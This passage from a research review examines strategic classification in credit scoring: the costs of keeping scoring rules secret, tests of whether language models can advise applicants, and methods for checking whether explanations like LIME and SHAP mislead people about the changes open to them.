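Wang and colleagues assume that people under secrecy don't change the hidden feature. In practice, people ask friends, read advice online and compare results. In Germany, the OpenSCHUFA campaign asked the public to donate data so it could work out how the credit bureau SCHUFA calculates its scores. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when people act on guesses formed this way.

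They start with a firm that has already designed its rule to withstand gaming. Suppose a bank's good risks are the applicants who really have at least £2,000 in savings, and applicants are willing to top up their balances by as much as £500 to get a loan. The bank therefore publishes a cutoff of £2,500. Applicants who have between £2,000 and £2,500 top up and get the loan, while those with less than £2,000 cannot reach the cutoff, so the bank makes no mistakes.

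Now suppose the bank hides the cutoff and applicants gather from their friends that it is £2,450. A woman with £2,100 tops up to £2,450, seeing no reason to go further, and the bank refuses her. A man with £2,470 thinks he is safe and does nothing, and the bank refuses him too. The guess is only £50 too low, but the bank now refuses every good applicant with between £2,000 and £2,500. If applicants had guessed £50 too high, only those with less than £2,050 would have lost out.

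Ghalme and colleagues call the inputs on which the guess and the real rule differ the disagreement set, which in the example runs from £2,450 to £2,500. The enlargement set contains everyone whose result changes because they respond to the guess, and here it runs from £2,000 to £2,500. It can be much larger than the disagreement set because people who change their features tend to stop just past the cutoff they believe in, where even a small error in the guess can change their result. Ghalme and colleagues prove that everyone in the enlargement set, which includes some good risks, would have been accepted under disclosure and is refused under secrecy.

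The price of opacity is the resulting loss of accuracy:

price of opacity = error rate when people respond to their guess − error rate when people respond to the real rule

These definitions imply that secrecy must reduce accuracy if the share of applicants in the enlargement set is more than twice the published rule's error rate. In tests on artificial data and a large set of loan requests, Ghalme and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy could be large, and that secrecy harmed applicants with few social connections most.

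Secrecy can also reduce the bank's errors. Suppose the bank set its cutoff at £2,000 without allowing for gaming. If it published the cutoff, bad risks with £1,500 or more would top up and get loans. If it kept the cutoff secret and they guessed £1,950, they would stop short and the bank would correctly refuse them. Secrecy can therefore protect a badly designed rule by accident, but the bank neither controls nor knows what applicants will guess. If it could predict their guess, it could design the rule around it, much as it would design a published rule around people who know the cutoff.

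People may also learn a rule correctly but too late. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, consider a decision-maker that judges one person after another and revises its rule as it learns from its mistakes. People do not see the current rule, so they respond to a weighted average of the earlier ones, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one after it. If γ is close to 0, people look only at the latest past rule, as students might look at last year's admission cutoff. If γ is close to 1, they give old rules almost as much weight as recent ones.

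The results concern the number of mistakes in the worst case. Let d be the number of mistakes that the best learner might have to make if nobody changed any features (the technical name is the Littlestone dimension). Let k_out be the largest number of positions that one person can move to, where a position is a full set of feature values, and k_in the largest number of starting positions from which people can reach the same place. Leaving out constant factors, the bounds are:

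rule disclosed: k_out × d

rule hidden: at most k_in × k_out × ln(k_in × k_out) × d ÷ (1 − γ)

A cautious method can also limit mistakes under secrecy to roughly the number of rules the decision-maker is considering, which is a better limit when there are few rules. Shao and colleagues prove that the factor 1 ÷ (1 − γ) is unavoidable in some situations and the factor k_in in others, but they have not shown that both are ever unavoidable in full at the same time.

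The first factor arises because people remember old rules for a long time. Suppose a bank used to approve people who opened a second card, and now approves people who pay down the first one instead. Good borrowers who go by their friends' experience keep opening second cards, and the bank keeps refusing them until people forget the old rule. With γ at 0.9, the factor is 10. The second factor arises because the bank learns less from a refusal when applicants don't know the rule. An applicant who knows the rule and sees no way to pass it leaves her features alone, so the bank sees her as she is. If she has to guess, she may change them anyway, and the bank cannot tell which of the k_in possible positions she started from.

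These bounds are weaker evidence against secrecy than they may appear. The factor k_in also arises under disclosure if people who cannot pass sometimes change their features for no reason. The bounds describe the worst case for a decision-maker that does not randomise, and they assume some available rule would judge everyone correctly once people had responded to it. A bank that used this rule from the start would make no mistakes, whether or not it kept the rule secret. If it found the rule later and kept it secret, it could go on making mistakes until people had forgotten its earlier rules. The results apply most clearly to organisations that change their rules often, as some do to stay ahead of gaming.

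### Groups that learn different things

If people learn a hidden rule from friends, what they know depends on who their friends are. Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues (2021), in *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning*, model groups whose members see one another's features and scores and use them to estimate the rule. A group in which nobody has a mortgage cannot learn how a mortgage affects the score. Its members are cautious and leave alone any feature they know nothing about. In the model, the change that a member of a group makes is

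change in features = A⁻¹ × Π × w

where w lists the weights in the real rule, Π keeps only the part that the group can learn from its own members, and A describes how costly each change is for that group, including the way one change can drag other features with it.

The decision-maker in this model chooses the rule that produces the greatest total improvement in people's true quality across the groups. Bechavod and colleagues prove that some groups can still end up worse than they started. For example, the rule may reward lower card use because most people who cut it become better risks, while people in a poorer group cut it by falling behind on rent. All the groups improve if the same changes take them similar effort. They also improve if they learn about entirely separate features, because the decision-maker can then choose each weight to suit the only group that responds to it. Experiments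 with Taiwanese credit data and US income data supported the theory.

Full disclosure does not guarantee equal results, because some groups would still find it harder than others to change what the model measures. In *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning*, Avasarala, Wang and Ziani (2025) model groups that differ in this way and assume everyone receives a noisy signal of the rule. If people interpret the signal rationally, the gap between the groups is often smallest at an intermediate level of transparency.

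### What language models can guess

An applicant without well-informed friends can now ask a chatbot. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, tested how good the advice would be. They trained a simple scoring rule for each of five tasks. For each task, they asked three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5) how much effort each of 1,000 simulated people should put into each feature the person could change, and in which direction. The prompts included the person's profile, the names of those features and a formula for the cost of effort, but not the rule or any past decisions.

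Xie and colleagues compared the advice with a theoretical best response calculated from the rule. The table shows the average rise in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Best response, using the rule | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.273 | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.312 |
| Personal income | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Law school | 0.081 | 0.072 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| Loan approval | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
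| Public assistance | 0.215 | 0.219 | 0.220 | 0.179 |

In hiring, law school and public assistance, at least one model did about as well without the rule as the theoretical response did with it. A model can score higher than the theoretical response because the figures do not subtract effort, and the models sometimes recommended more effort than the result was worth. Keeping the weights secret would have achieved very little in these tasks. These results also weaken Cofone and Strandburg's claim that a list of features is hard to exploit without the weights.

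Loan approval was different because the rule was odd. The best response put most of the effort into taking out more property loans, and even lowered the person's monthly income. GPT-5 gave the common-sense advice to earn more, owe less and use less of the card limit, and scores hardly moved. Secrecy did block gaming here. When Xie and colleagues used the rule itself to measure people's true quality, counting only the features they had classed as causal, the best response raised quality by just 0.001, so nearly all of its effect on the score was gaming. But when they used a neural network to measure true quality, GPT-5's advice raised quality by 0.092 and the score by only 0.002, so people who had become much better risks would have scored barely higher.

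These were simulations in which everyone followed the advice exactly and the researchers decided which features were causal. The three models are also more than a year old. A newer model may reason better about what lenders want, but it cannot deduce an arbitrary weight from common sense. It would need data, such as refusal letters, which language models make easier to gather and compare.

A bank considering secrecy should therefore assume that applicants already know whatever a well-informed adviser could guess. It can measure what secrecy would still protect by repeating the experiment on its own model. It would give a current language model a sample of applicants' profiles and everything the bank already tells the public, including the reasons in its refusal letters, and record how far the changes the language model recommends raise the applicants' scores. It would then repeat the test,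 adding the information it is thinking of disclosing. The difference between the two results, counting only changes that do not make people better borrowers, is the gaming that secrecy could prevent.

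## Checking an explanation separately for features people can and cannot change

A bank that explains its scores needs to know whether the explanation is right about the things applicants might change. A single figure for overall fidelity is not enough to tell. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) reports surrogate models with an R² of 0.81 to 0.95 for a model that grades essays. The variation they miss may be trivial, or it may include the effects of features a student would work on.

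### A surrogate with an R² of 0.93

Suppose a bank's model has two features. A is fixed, such as a summary of past repayments, and B is changeable. Among applicants, A and B are independent, and each follows the standard normal distribution (a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). The model computes

score = 5A + B²

The best linear surrogate is

surrogate score = 5A + 1

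B has no weight in the surrogate because high and low values of B raise the score equally, so the best straight-line fit to B² is flat. The surrogate instead adds a constant 1, the average of B². The variance of the real score is 27, of which 25 comes from A and 2 from B². The surrogate reproduces only the part from A, so its R² is 25/27, or about 0.93.

An applicant who raises B from 1 to 2 gains 3 points, because B² rises from 1 to 4, but anyone who trusts this formula will conclude that changing B is pointless. The high R² comes entirely from A, which nobody can change. If the weight on A were 10 instead of 5, R² would rise to 0.98, and the surrogate would be just as wrong about B.

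Measuring R² again on changed records doesn't help much. If every applicant raises B by 1, R² on the new records is still 0.77, because A still accounts for most of the variation. The error becomes obvious only when the analyst compares changes in the score, because subtracting the old score from the new one removes A and leaves only the surrogate's errors about B. The surrogate predicts no change for anyone, but 69% of applicants gain and the rest lose, and the surrogate is wrong by 1.8 points on average. R² on the changes is −0.25, which is worse than predicting the average gain for everyone.

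Explanations of single cases can fail here too. A linear formula fitted very close to an applicant with B at −1 has a slope of −2, so it predicts that she would lose 6 points by moving to 2, when she would actually gain 3. SHAP, which measures people against the average, gives B an attribution of B² − 1, which is zero for the applicant with B at 1 even though that applicant could gain 3 points.

### Testing the changes themselves

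An analyst who can run both the model and the surrogate can check for such errors in four steps:

1. Take a sample of people and list the changes open to each of them.
2. For each change from x to x′, calculate the predicted change in score, g(x′) − g(x), and the actual change, f(x′) − f(x), where g is the surrogate and f is the black-box model.
3. Work out how often the two have the same sign, how far apart they are on average, and what share of the predicted gains are larger than the actual gains.
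4. Report these figures for each changeable feature, apart from overall fidelity.

This is ordinary fidelity, applied to feasible changes instead of existing records. The table shows how it might work for the linear formula from the start of the report, with invented figures for the black-box model.

| Change | Predicted change in score | Actual change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Our applicant cuts her card use from 80% to 35% of the limit | +0.090 | +0.020 |
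| She raises her income from £30,000 to £35,000 | +0.020 | +0.025 |
| Another applicant cuts his card use from 60% to 30% | +0.060 | +0.050 |
| Another cuts his card use from 10% to zero | +0.020 | −0.010 |
| Another raises her income from £25,000 to £30,000 | +0.020 | +0.055 |

The signs agree in four of the five cases, and the average error is 0.03. The formula overstates all three gains involving card use and understates both gains from income. The bank could correct the weight on card use, or at least stop telling people to rely on it. Vo and colleagues derive a formal condition for avoiding overstated gains, which LIME and SHAP are not designed to meet.

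The results depend on which changes the analyst lists. A surrogate may predict the effects of tiny changes well but those of large ones badly, so the list should include changes big enough to affect the decision and leave out impossible ones. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, generated altered records from US census data by adding random noise to five numerical features. About 73% of the altered records broke a physical constraint, mostly because they contained negative capital gains or losses. Preserving the correlations between features did not help. When Burger instead drew real records from among each person's closest matches, none broke the constraints.

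The choice of test cases matters even when all of them are possible. In an experiment on artificial data, Burger fitted surrogates around 50 points on a model's decision boundary. The squared error close to those points was 0.109, about twice the overall figure of 0.054. Only 4.3% of the test cases were that close, so they had little effect on the overall figure. In lending, people close to the boundary have the most reason to act on an explanation.

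Features people cannot change need a different test. An applicant cannot undo a missed payment, but she can dispute a false record of one. The analyst can delete missed payments from a sample of records and compare the predicted effect on the model's output with the actual effect. If the two are close, the explanation can help people decide which errors in their records are worth disputing.

No published study appears to report a surrogate's fidelity separately for fixed and changeable features. The closest measurement is of CLEAR, White and Garcez's method for estimating how far a single feature must move to reach the decision boundary. In one experiment on the census data, *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier* (2019) reports an average R² (adjusted for the number of features) of 0.97 and 98% agreement with the model's classifications, but only 59% of the estimated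 changes fell within the study's tolerance of the true ones. A small error in the score can produce a large error in the distance to the boundary. In one of the study's examples, a neural network gave a probability of 0.40 and LIME estimated 0.48, so the calculation from LIME's estimate started much too close to the boundary.

### Reasons that offer no recourse

Many lenders send applicants a list of reasons with no numbers, so there are no predicted gains to test. Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, devised a test for such lists. The responsiveness score of a feature is the share of the permitted changes to it that would turn a refusal into an approval:

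responsiveness score = permitted changes that lead to approval ÷ all permitted changes

In one example, a 24-year-old has three loans and no guarantor. She could reduce her loans to two, one or none. The model would approve her with two or none but, oddly, not with one, so loans score 2/3. Finding a guarantor would always work, so it scores 1. Age scores 0 because she cannot change it. If every feature scores 0, either she cannot get approved or she must change several features together.

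The calculation uses the black-box model itself, so it avoids the error a surrogate model would introduce. The analyst first writes down constraints, such as that education can only increase and that a longer account history makes a person older. The computer then tries every permitted change or, for a continuous feature such as income, a random sample. Cheon and colleagues used 500 samples per feature, so that if none led to approval, they could be 99% confident that at most 1% of the permitted changes would.

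They tested LIME and SHAP on three public lending datasets: 5,842 records of home-equity credit from the scoring company FICO, 1,000 German credit records, and 120,268 records from a competition on the data science site Kaggle. For each refused applicant, they took each method's four highest-ranked features, in line with the US guidance on how many reasons to give. The table gives the results for two kinds of model, as percentages of refused applicants.

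| Data and model | Could get approved by changing one feature | LIME lists such a feature | SHAP lists such a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity, logistic regression | 41.0% | 7.3% | 22.7% |
| Home equity, boosted trees | 25.3% | 6.8% | 17.7% |
| German credit, logistic regression | 74.2% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| German credit, boosted trees | 68.2% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Kaggle, logistic regression | 72.4% | 34.5% | 53.2% |
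| Kaggle, boosted trees | 76.0% | 58.2% | 56.7% |

Depending on the data and the model, between 42% and 100% of the lists contained no feature that could secure approval by itself. Only part of this is due to LIME and SHAP. In the first row, no change would have got 22% of refused applicants approved, and another 37% had to change at least two features. Some of that 37% may have received a list of features that would work in combination, but this measure still counts such a list as a failure. Among the 41% who could succeed with one change, SHAP listed a suitable feature for just over half. On the German data, where only 9 of the 36 features are changeable, it did so for almost nobody.

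An obvious remedy is to drop the fixed features before choosing the top four. With logistic regression, this raised SHAP's figure from zero to 35% on the German data, but only from 23% to 30% on the home-equity data. Changing a feature may still not help a particular applicant, either at all or within the range open to her.

A list of responsive features can still mislead people if it omits the direction and size of the change needed. Cheon and colleagues found an applicant using 99% of her available credit whom the model would approve at 66% but not at 55%. Another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, could get the loan only by earning at least 581 less. In this test, which used boosted trees on the Kaggle data, fewer than 7% of the lists from SHAP and LIME included a feature that could win approval on its own when changed in the direction people would expect, at every value past some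 threshold. These cases also show faults in the model, and a bank that finds its model rewarding lower income should fix that before working on explanations.

Responsiveness scores are upper bounds, because Cheon and colleagues imposed only constraints that nobody could dispute. In the basic version, an easy change also counts the same as one that would take years. Nor do the scores separate improvement from gaming. For one refused applicant, SHAP listed late payments, card use, age and number of dependants. The responsive features were monthly income and whether she had multiple credit lines, and any permitted change to the credit lines would have led to approval. Knowing this would help someone gaming the model at least as much as an honest applicant. A bank can calculate the scores before it publishes anything to find the obvious targets for gaming, which are features that are easy to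 change and have high scores.

### When similar people need different advice

An auditor might also want similar applicants to receive similar explanations. Fokkema and colleagues prove that this can be incompatible with giving people useful advice. They call an attribution method recourse sensitive if it points each person towards a change that is within reach and brings enough benefit, whenever such a change exists. They call it robust if small differences between people never make the attributions jump. For any way of measuring benefit, there is a model for which no attribution method has both properties. The result also covers counterfactual explanations, because the difference between a person's features and the recommended ones also gives a direction of change.

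The problem arises even with a squared feature like B². Suppose applicants want 3 more points and can move B by at most 2. Anyone with B above 0.25 has to raise it, anyone below −0.25 has to lower it, and anyone in between can do either. The attribution must therefore be positive above 0.25 and negative below −0.25. If it changes continuously with B, it must be zero somewhere between those values, and an applicant at that point learns nothing from it, although she could succeed by moving in either direction.

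One of the researchers had struggled to get a photo accepted for a Dutch railway card, which inspired a more practical example. The researchers built a program that accepts a photo if the squared difference in brightness between the person and the background is large enough. For one rejected photo, every explanation method they tried, including LIME and SHAP, gave all the pixels the same value. None of these explanations helped, although a darker background would have solved the problem.

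Some models avoid this conflict between usefulness and stability. With a linear model, the smallest change that leads to approval is both useful and stable. The same is true if the approved region is convex, so that everyone on a straight line between two approved applicants is also approved. Adding a single squared feature can break this condition. When the two goals conflict, Fokkema and colleagues would put usefulness first, and they suggest describing all the available routes to approval instead of just one. A lender could pass an audit that tests only stability by sending people in the middle an explanation that doesn't help them.

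Explanations can also vary for the same person, because methods like LIME rely on random samples. Burger fitted surrogates to two samples drawn in the same way and found that the top-ranked feature changed in 8% of cases. Shuffling all the features independently in the sample raised this to 20%. The average error against the model stayed at about 0.0065. Two surrogates can therefore fit equally well and still give an applicant different advice. Trying the recommended changes on the real model can show which advice to follow, but comparing overall fidelity cannot.

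### Groups that get worse explanations

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, compared fidelity between groups defined by sex or race. Their four datasets covered income, the bar exam, reoffending and deaths in intensive care. The largest gap arose when LIME explained a neural network that predicted which law students would pass the bar exam. For the racial group with the worst explanations, LIME agreed with the network 21 percentage points less often than average. On the income data, the gap between men and women was also about 21 points. Global surrogates produced smaller gaps, though the group of law students with the worst explanations was still 11 to 14 points below average.

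When the black-box model was a logistic regression, which is close to linear, LIME's gaps never exceeded 2.4 points. SHAP showed no gaps when it used every feature, because its attributions then add up exactly to the score. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited it to fewer features, much as a lender does when it gives four reasons. A training method that emphasizes misclassified cases narrowed LIME's gaps on three of the four datasets but did not close them.

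In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of these gaps between groups by training models on artificial data with known properties and explaining them with LIME. The biggest cause was concept shift, where a feature relates to the outcome differently in different groups. With a strong shift, the gap reached 28 points for a neural network that did not use group membership and 6 points for one that did. Covariate shift, here a lack of training data on part of one group's range, caused gaps of up to 4.5 points. Small samples and omitted variables each caused gaps of up to 1.6 points.

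On real income data, including the group had the opposite effect. The gap was 7.8 points for a network that used sex and 6.7 points for one that did not. A bank therefore cannot assume that adding or removing such a feature will make its explanations fairer, even where the law allows either, and has to measure the gap on its own model.

Both studies measured agreement on existing or artificial records, not on changes that people might make. Concept shift could make an explanation even more misleading about such changes. Suppose each extra £1,000 of income adds 0.008 to a homeowner's score and nothing to a tenant's. A linear surrogate fitted to equal numbers of both, with the same spread of incomes, would give everyone a weight of 0.004, the figure in the bank's formula. Homeowners would underestimate the value of a pay rise, and tenants would expect a benefit they wouldn't get. An analyst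 who followed the four steps above but averaged the errors over everyone might find that they cancelled out. The analyst therefore needs to split the errors by group as well as by feature.

### What the complex model adds

Lenders use complex models because they predict better than simple ones. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) examines whether a faithful surrogate keeps that advantage. Its linearity score is the R² of the best linear surrogate, measured against a neural network's outputs. A score of 1 means the network behaves exactly like a linear formula. The model 5A + B² would score 0.93.

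A network that Eshbaugh trained to predict medical insurance costs had a linearity score of 0.92. The network explained 87% of the variation in actual costs, and a linear model trained directly on the costs explained 78%. The linear surrogate, which was fitted to the network's predictions, explained only 67%. Some of the shortfall between the two linear models probably reflects the network's errors, because the best linear fit to a perfect predictor would also be the best linear fit to the costs. This was one small network on one dataset, so the size of the loss may not be typical.

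In a second test, Eshbaugh trained a network on Californian house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income range. The linearity score was about 0.65 in that range but fell to 0.29 for the 10% of homes with the lowest incomes. In the top 10% the score stayed near 0.65, so the surrogate still matched the network's predictions, but those predictions no longer tracked prices, and the surrogate's were more accurate.

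A bank should therefore use repayment data, rather than a surrogate's weights, to decide which changes are improvements. The complex model may also be more accurate because of patterns that the surrogate leaves out. If repayment actually depends on B², then B² is the bank's only reason to prefer the complex model to a linear one, and the explanation omits it.

### Who bears the error

Errors about changeable features can discourage real changes as well as faked ones. An applicant who believes the formula 5A + 1 has no reason to change B or to fake a change in it. A bank may be tempted to leave such errors uncorrected because they can hinder gaming, but they may even favour dishonest applicants, since someone set on gaming the model is more likely to ask around or test different applications than someone who trusts the bank's letter.

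A poor surrogate mostly harms applicants. The bank still decides with the black-box model, so its decisions are no less accurate. The bank may even benefit when the surrogate overstates how much paying off debts would help, if people pay them off and become safer customers without getting the loan they expected. A bank that checks only for errors that cost it money could easily miss these errors.

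An explanation that understates the gain from a change can do as much harm as one that overstates it. The woman who spent £400 on cutting her card use, and was refused anyway, lost £400. Suppose instead that the cut would have got her the £900 benefit of the loan, but she did nothing because the formula gave card use no weight. She would have missed a net gain of £500. She can complain about the first error because she knows something went wrong, but she would never find out about the second, so an auditor has to look for it by running the changes through the model.

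## Predicting what people will do with an approximation

An exaggerated weight on card use costs our applicant £400 only if she believes the formula and acts on it. A more suspicious applicant might cut her card use further to be safe, or not change it. To predict whether giving people an approximation will change their behaviour differently from disclosing the full model or disclosing nothing, a bank therefore needs some idea of how people interpret explanations. Researchers have mostly assumed an answer, and their assumptions differ.

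### Four assumptions about the recipient

Suppose again that the woman has only the linear formula. According to it, she would get a loan worth £900 to her if she cut her card use to 35% of the limit, which would cost her £400. The black-box model would approve her only at 20%, which would cost her £600. If she had the full model and could follow it, she would cut to 20% and gain £300. If the bank told her nothing and she had no other advice, she would probably do nothing.

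The usual assumption is that she treats the formula as if it were the model, so she cuts to 35% and loses £400. Avasarala and colleagues call people who respond in this way naive. Xie and colleagues made a similar assumption when they tested chatbots' advice. Their theoretical best response is that of a person who knows only a straight-line approximation of the rule at her own position, reasoning that people struggle to learn a complicated rule.

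She might instead treat the formula as evidence. Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, assume that people start with a probability for each rule the decision-maker might be using and discard the rules that its disclosures exclude. They then choose the change that maximises

probability of approval × value of approval − cost of the change

Suppose that, after reading the formula, the woman sees a 60% chance that 35% is low enough, a 30% chance that she needs to reach 20%, and a 10% chance that no cut would be enough. Cutting to 35% is worth 0.6 × £900 − £400 = £140 to her on average, and cutting to 20% is worth 0.9 × £900 − £600 = £210. She cuts to 20% and gets the loan. Her doubt leads her to cut further here, although stronger doubt would deter her, as it can under secrecy. Few people are likely to do such sums. Cohen and colleagues prove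 that finding the best response is computationally intractable in general but manageable for some simple kinds of rule and cost.

A person who guards against the worst case judges each change by the least favourable model that the explanation leaves open, without using probabilities. Our applicant would do nothing, because she cannot exclude a model under which no cut is enough. She would act if the bank guaranteed that 20% would be low enough. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) study people who know only a set of possible rules, such as a range for each weight, and not how likely each rule is.

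Finally, she might do nothing unless someone shows her a clear gain. Vo and colleagues assume this of people who receive an action recommendation, arguing that they avoid costly experiments with uncertain results, particularly where each loan application brings a fee or a credit check. The formula alone would not persuade such a person to act, because it does not give her the real model's score after the change.

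A bank that publishes a vague formula to discourage gaming relies on people being cautious in one of the last two ways. If they take the formula literally, it will encourage them to make changes, including faked ones, and some of these changes will fail.

None of these assumptions gives a prediction for SHAP, whose values can change sign depending on the comparison group. Vo and colleagues illustrate this with a model that computes x₁ − x₂², where a lower score is better, and a person whose x₂ is 4. Raising x₂ would always help her. If x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the comparison group, SHAP gives the feature −3, which suggests that her x₂ is already an advantage. If it is spread evenly between 2 and 8, SHAP gives the feature +12, which suggests that the same x₂ is a disadvantage.

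### The condition against overstated gains

Vo and colleagues ask when a surrogate is safe for people who treat it as the model. Their main example is insurance, where a lower score is better. Suppose a person can change her features from x₀ to x at cost c. Let g be the black-box model and f the surrogate. The surrogate predicts that the change will lower her score by f(x₀) − f(x), while the real reduction is g(x₀) − g(x). Vo and colleagues call a response harmful if it leaves her worse off than doing nothing.

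Their Theorem 3.2 states that if a surrogate never leads a person at x₀ into a harmful response, whatever her costs, then

f(x₀) − f(x) ≤ g(x₀) − g(x) for every x where g(x) < g(x₀)

In words, the surrogate must not overstate the gain from any change that really helps. To see why, suppose it does. A safer car would cut a driver's premium by £50, but the surrogate predicts a cut of £80. Now imagine a driver for whom the safer car costs £60 and every other change is too expensive to look attractive. He buys the car, expecting to come out £20 ahead, and ends up £10 behind. The same trap exists wherever the predicted gain is larger than the real one, because some cost always fits between them:

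g(x₀) − g(x) < c < f(x₀) − f(x)

The proof also has to cover a driver who prefers some other change that doesn't lower his real premium. He loses too, since he pays for the change and gets nothing.

Vo and colleagues also prove a result in the other direction. If the inequality holds for every change, helpful or not, nobody loses by trusting the surrogate. A person changes only if the predicted gain covers the cost, and the real gain is at least as large. There is a gap between the two results, because the theorem covers only changes that help, but the same reasoning closes it. A surrogate is safe at every possible cost exactly when

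predicted gain ≤ the larger of the real gain and zero

for every change. When the decision is simply yes or no, this means that the surrogate must never predict approval where the model would refuse. The bank could meet the condition by building in a safety margin, for example by telling the woman to aim for 20% instead of 35%.

Straight-line approximations easily break the condition. Suppose that each further £1,000 of debt an applicant pays off raises her score by less than the previous £1,000 did. A line that matches the model's slope at her present position gives every £1,000 the same benefit as the first, so it overstates her gains. If each further £1,000 instead raises her score by more than the last, the line understates her gains and is safe.

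The condition is strict because it covers every conceivable cost, including costs that make one change easy and all others prohibitively hard, so a surrogate can violate it without harming anyone whose costs are more ordinary. But it does nothing for people who miss a chance to improve their outcome. The formula 5A + 1, which gave the changeable feature B no weight, satisfies the condition for every change in B because it predicts no gain from any of them. A letter telling all applicants that nothing they do will help would also satisfy it.

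The same inequality has to hold for people who are not naive but have probabilistic beliefs about the model. For such a person, Vo and colleagues replace f with the average of the models she thinks possible, weighted by the probability she gives each one. People whose probabilities are accurate still gain on average, but an individual can lose.

### The same surrogate at different costs

How much harm an overstated gain does depends on how far people go. Take the model that Vo and colleagues use in their simulation,

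g(x) = x⁴ − x² + 1

where lower is again better, and a person at x = 1, whose score is 1. The slope there is 4x³ − 2x = 2, so the linear surrogate is f(x) = 1 + 2(x − 1). According to this line, every step to the left lowers her score by twice its length. In reality the score falls only as far as x = 0.71 and then rises again, reaching 1 at x = 0.

Suppose changing to x costs her (x − 1)². The surrogate predicts a gain of 2(1 − x), which exceeds that cost by the most at x = 0, so she moves there. She expects her score to fall by 2, for a net gain of 1 after a cost of 1. Her real score at x = 0 is still 1, so she bears the cost without lowering her score. If the cost is ten times as large, 10(x − 1)², she moves only to x = 0.9 and expects a net gain of 0.1. Her score falls by 0.154 to 0.846, and after a cost of 0.1 her net gain is about 0.05. The table adds a case in between and shows what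 she would have gained with the full model.

| Cost of changing | Where she moves | Net gain she expects | Net gain she gets | Net gain with the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x − 1)² | 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.19 |
| 2(x − 1)² | 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.31 | 0.16 |
| 10(x − 1)² | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

With no explanation, she would stay where she was and gain nothing. The approximation is therefore worse for her than no explanation if change is easy, but nearly as good as the full model if change is hard. She breaks even when the cost multiplier is about 4.1. The approximation overstates the gain in all three rows, but at the highest cost she stops before the error has grown large. Here the explanations do most damage to people who can change easily, because those people follow the approximation further. A bank might expect the explanations to do most damage to people who find it hard to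 change.

### The simulation with 100 people

Vo and colleagues simulated 100 people facing this model. Each person had a single feature, drawn from a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Changing it from x₀ to x reduced their payoff by α(x − x₀)², with α between 1 and 1.2. The researchers tested LIME's linear formula and a second-order Taylor expansion, which is a curve that matches the model's value, slope and curvature at the person's own position. Everyone believed the explanation and made whatever change looked best according to it. The Taylor expansions left 49% of people worse off than if they had done nothing, and LIME left 95% worse off. Action recommendations, which state the real score after the change, left nobody worse off.

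The simulation shows that a reasonable-looking local approximation can mislead most of the people who trust it. It doesn't show how often LIME harms real applicants, who have many features and may not trust the explanation. The 49% also depends on a narrow range of costs. With α close to 1, a person near x = 0 sees a predicted gain that grows almost as fast as the cost, so a long move appears to have little net cost. When the calculation is repeated with α at 1.25 or more, the Taylor expansion harms nobody at any starting point.

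LIME's figure is harder to interpret. A straight line that exactly matched the model's slope at each person's position would have harmed only about 20% of people at the original costs. The difference probably comes from how LIME fitted its line, which the bank or its software supplier chooses.

The comparison with action recommendations also assumes that people who receive a surrogate trust it completely and act on whatever it indicates, while people who receive a recommendation either follow it or change nothing. If people with surrogates were equally unwilling to act without a reliable figure, they would ignore the surrogate and lose nothing.

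### Experiments with real people

The experiment closest to the question used hotel reviews. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) recruited 173 online workers and gave most of them a version of BERT, an early language model, that classified reviews as genuine or fake. The participants had to guess the model's answer and then edit the review to make the model less confident of it. They could not change what the review reported about the stay, so an edit that reversed the classification was gaming, since it did nothing to make a fake review genuine. Each participant had 20 training reviews, some with explanations on screen, and 10 test reviews without them, and earned 20 cents for each reversal.

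Arora and colleagues built a global surrogate by running BERT on about 13,700 extra reviews and training a linear model to reproduce its answers, which it did 88.2% of the time. Some participants saw words highlighted according to the surrogate's weights. Others also saw a list of the 20 words that counted most towards each answer. The researchers compared these groups with people who saw explanations from LIME or integrated gradients (another method of scoring words), and with people who saw no explanation.

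| Explanation during training | Reviews reversed in training | Reviews reversed in the test | Average fall in confidence in the test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| LIME | 14.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 23.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| Surrogate's weights | 32.2% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| Surrogate's weights and word list | 40.6% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

People who had seen the surrogate's weights and the word list reversed about two and a half times as many test reviews as people who had seen nothing. The weights alone seemed to help too, but with about 25 people in each group, that result could be due to chance. LIME didn't help, although people followed it closely. In 67% of cases, the first word they replaced was among the 20% that LIME highlighted most strongly, compared with 47% for the surrogate's weights. This fits the assumption that people take an explanation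 at face value, even when it helps them little.

None of the explanations made people better at guessing the model's answers, which they got right 56% to 61% of the time. But applicants who can't predict a bank's decisions may still be able to exploit an approximation of its model, because they may only need to know a few things that push the score in the right direction.

Loan applicants are in a different position from Arora and colleagues' participants, who tried about seven edits per review, saw the model's response to each one, and lost only time when an edit failed. The woman who pays £400 off her card balance gets one answer, weeks later. The experiment also had no group that received BERT itself, so it compares an approximation with no explanation, but not with the full model.

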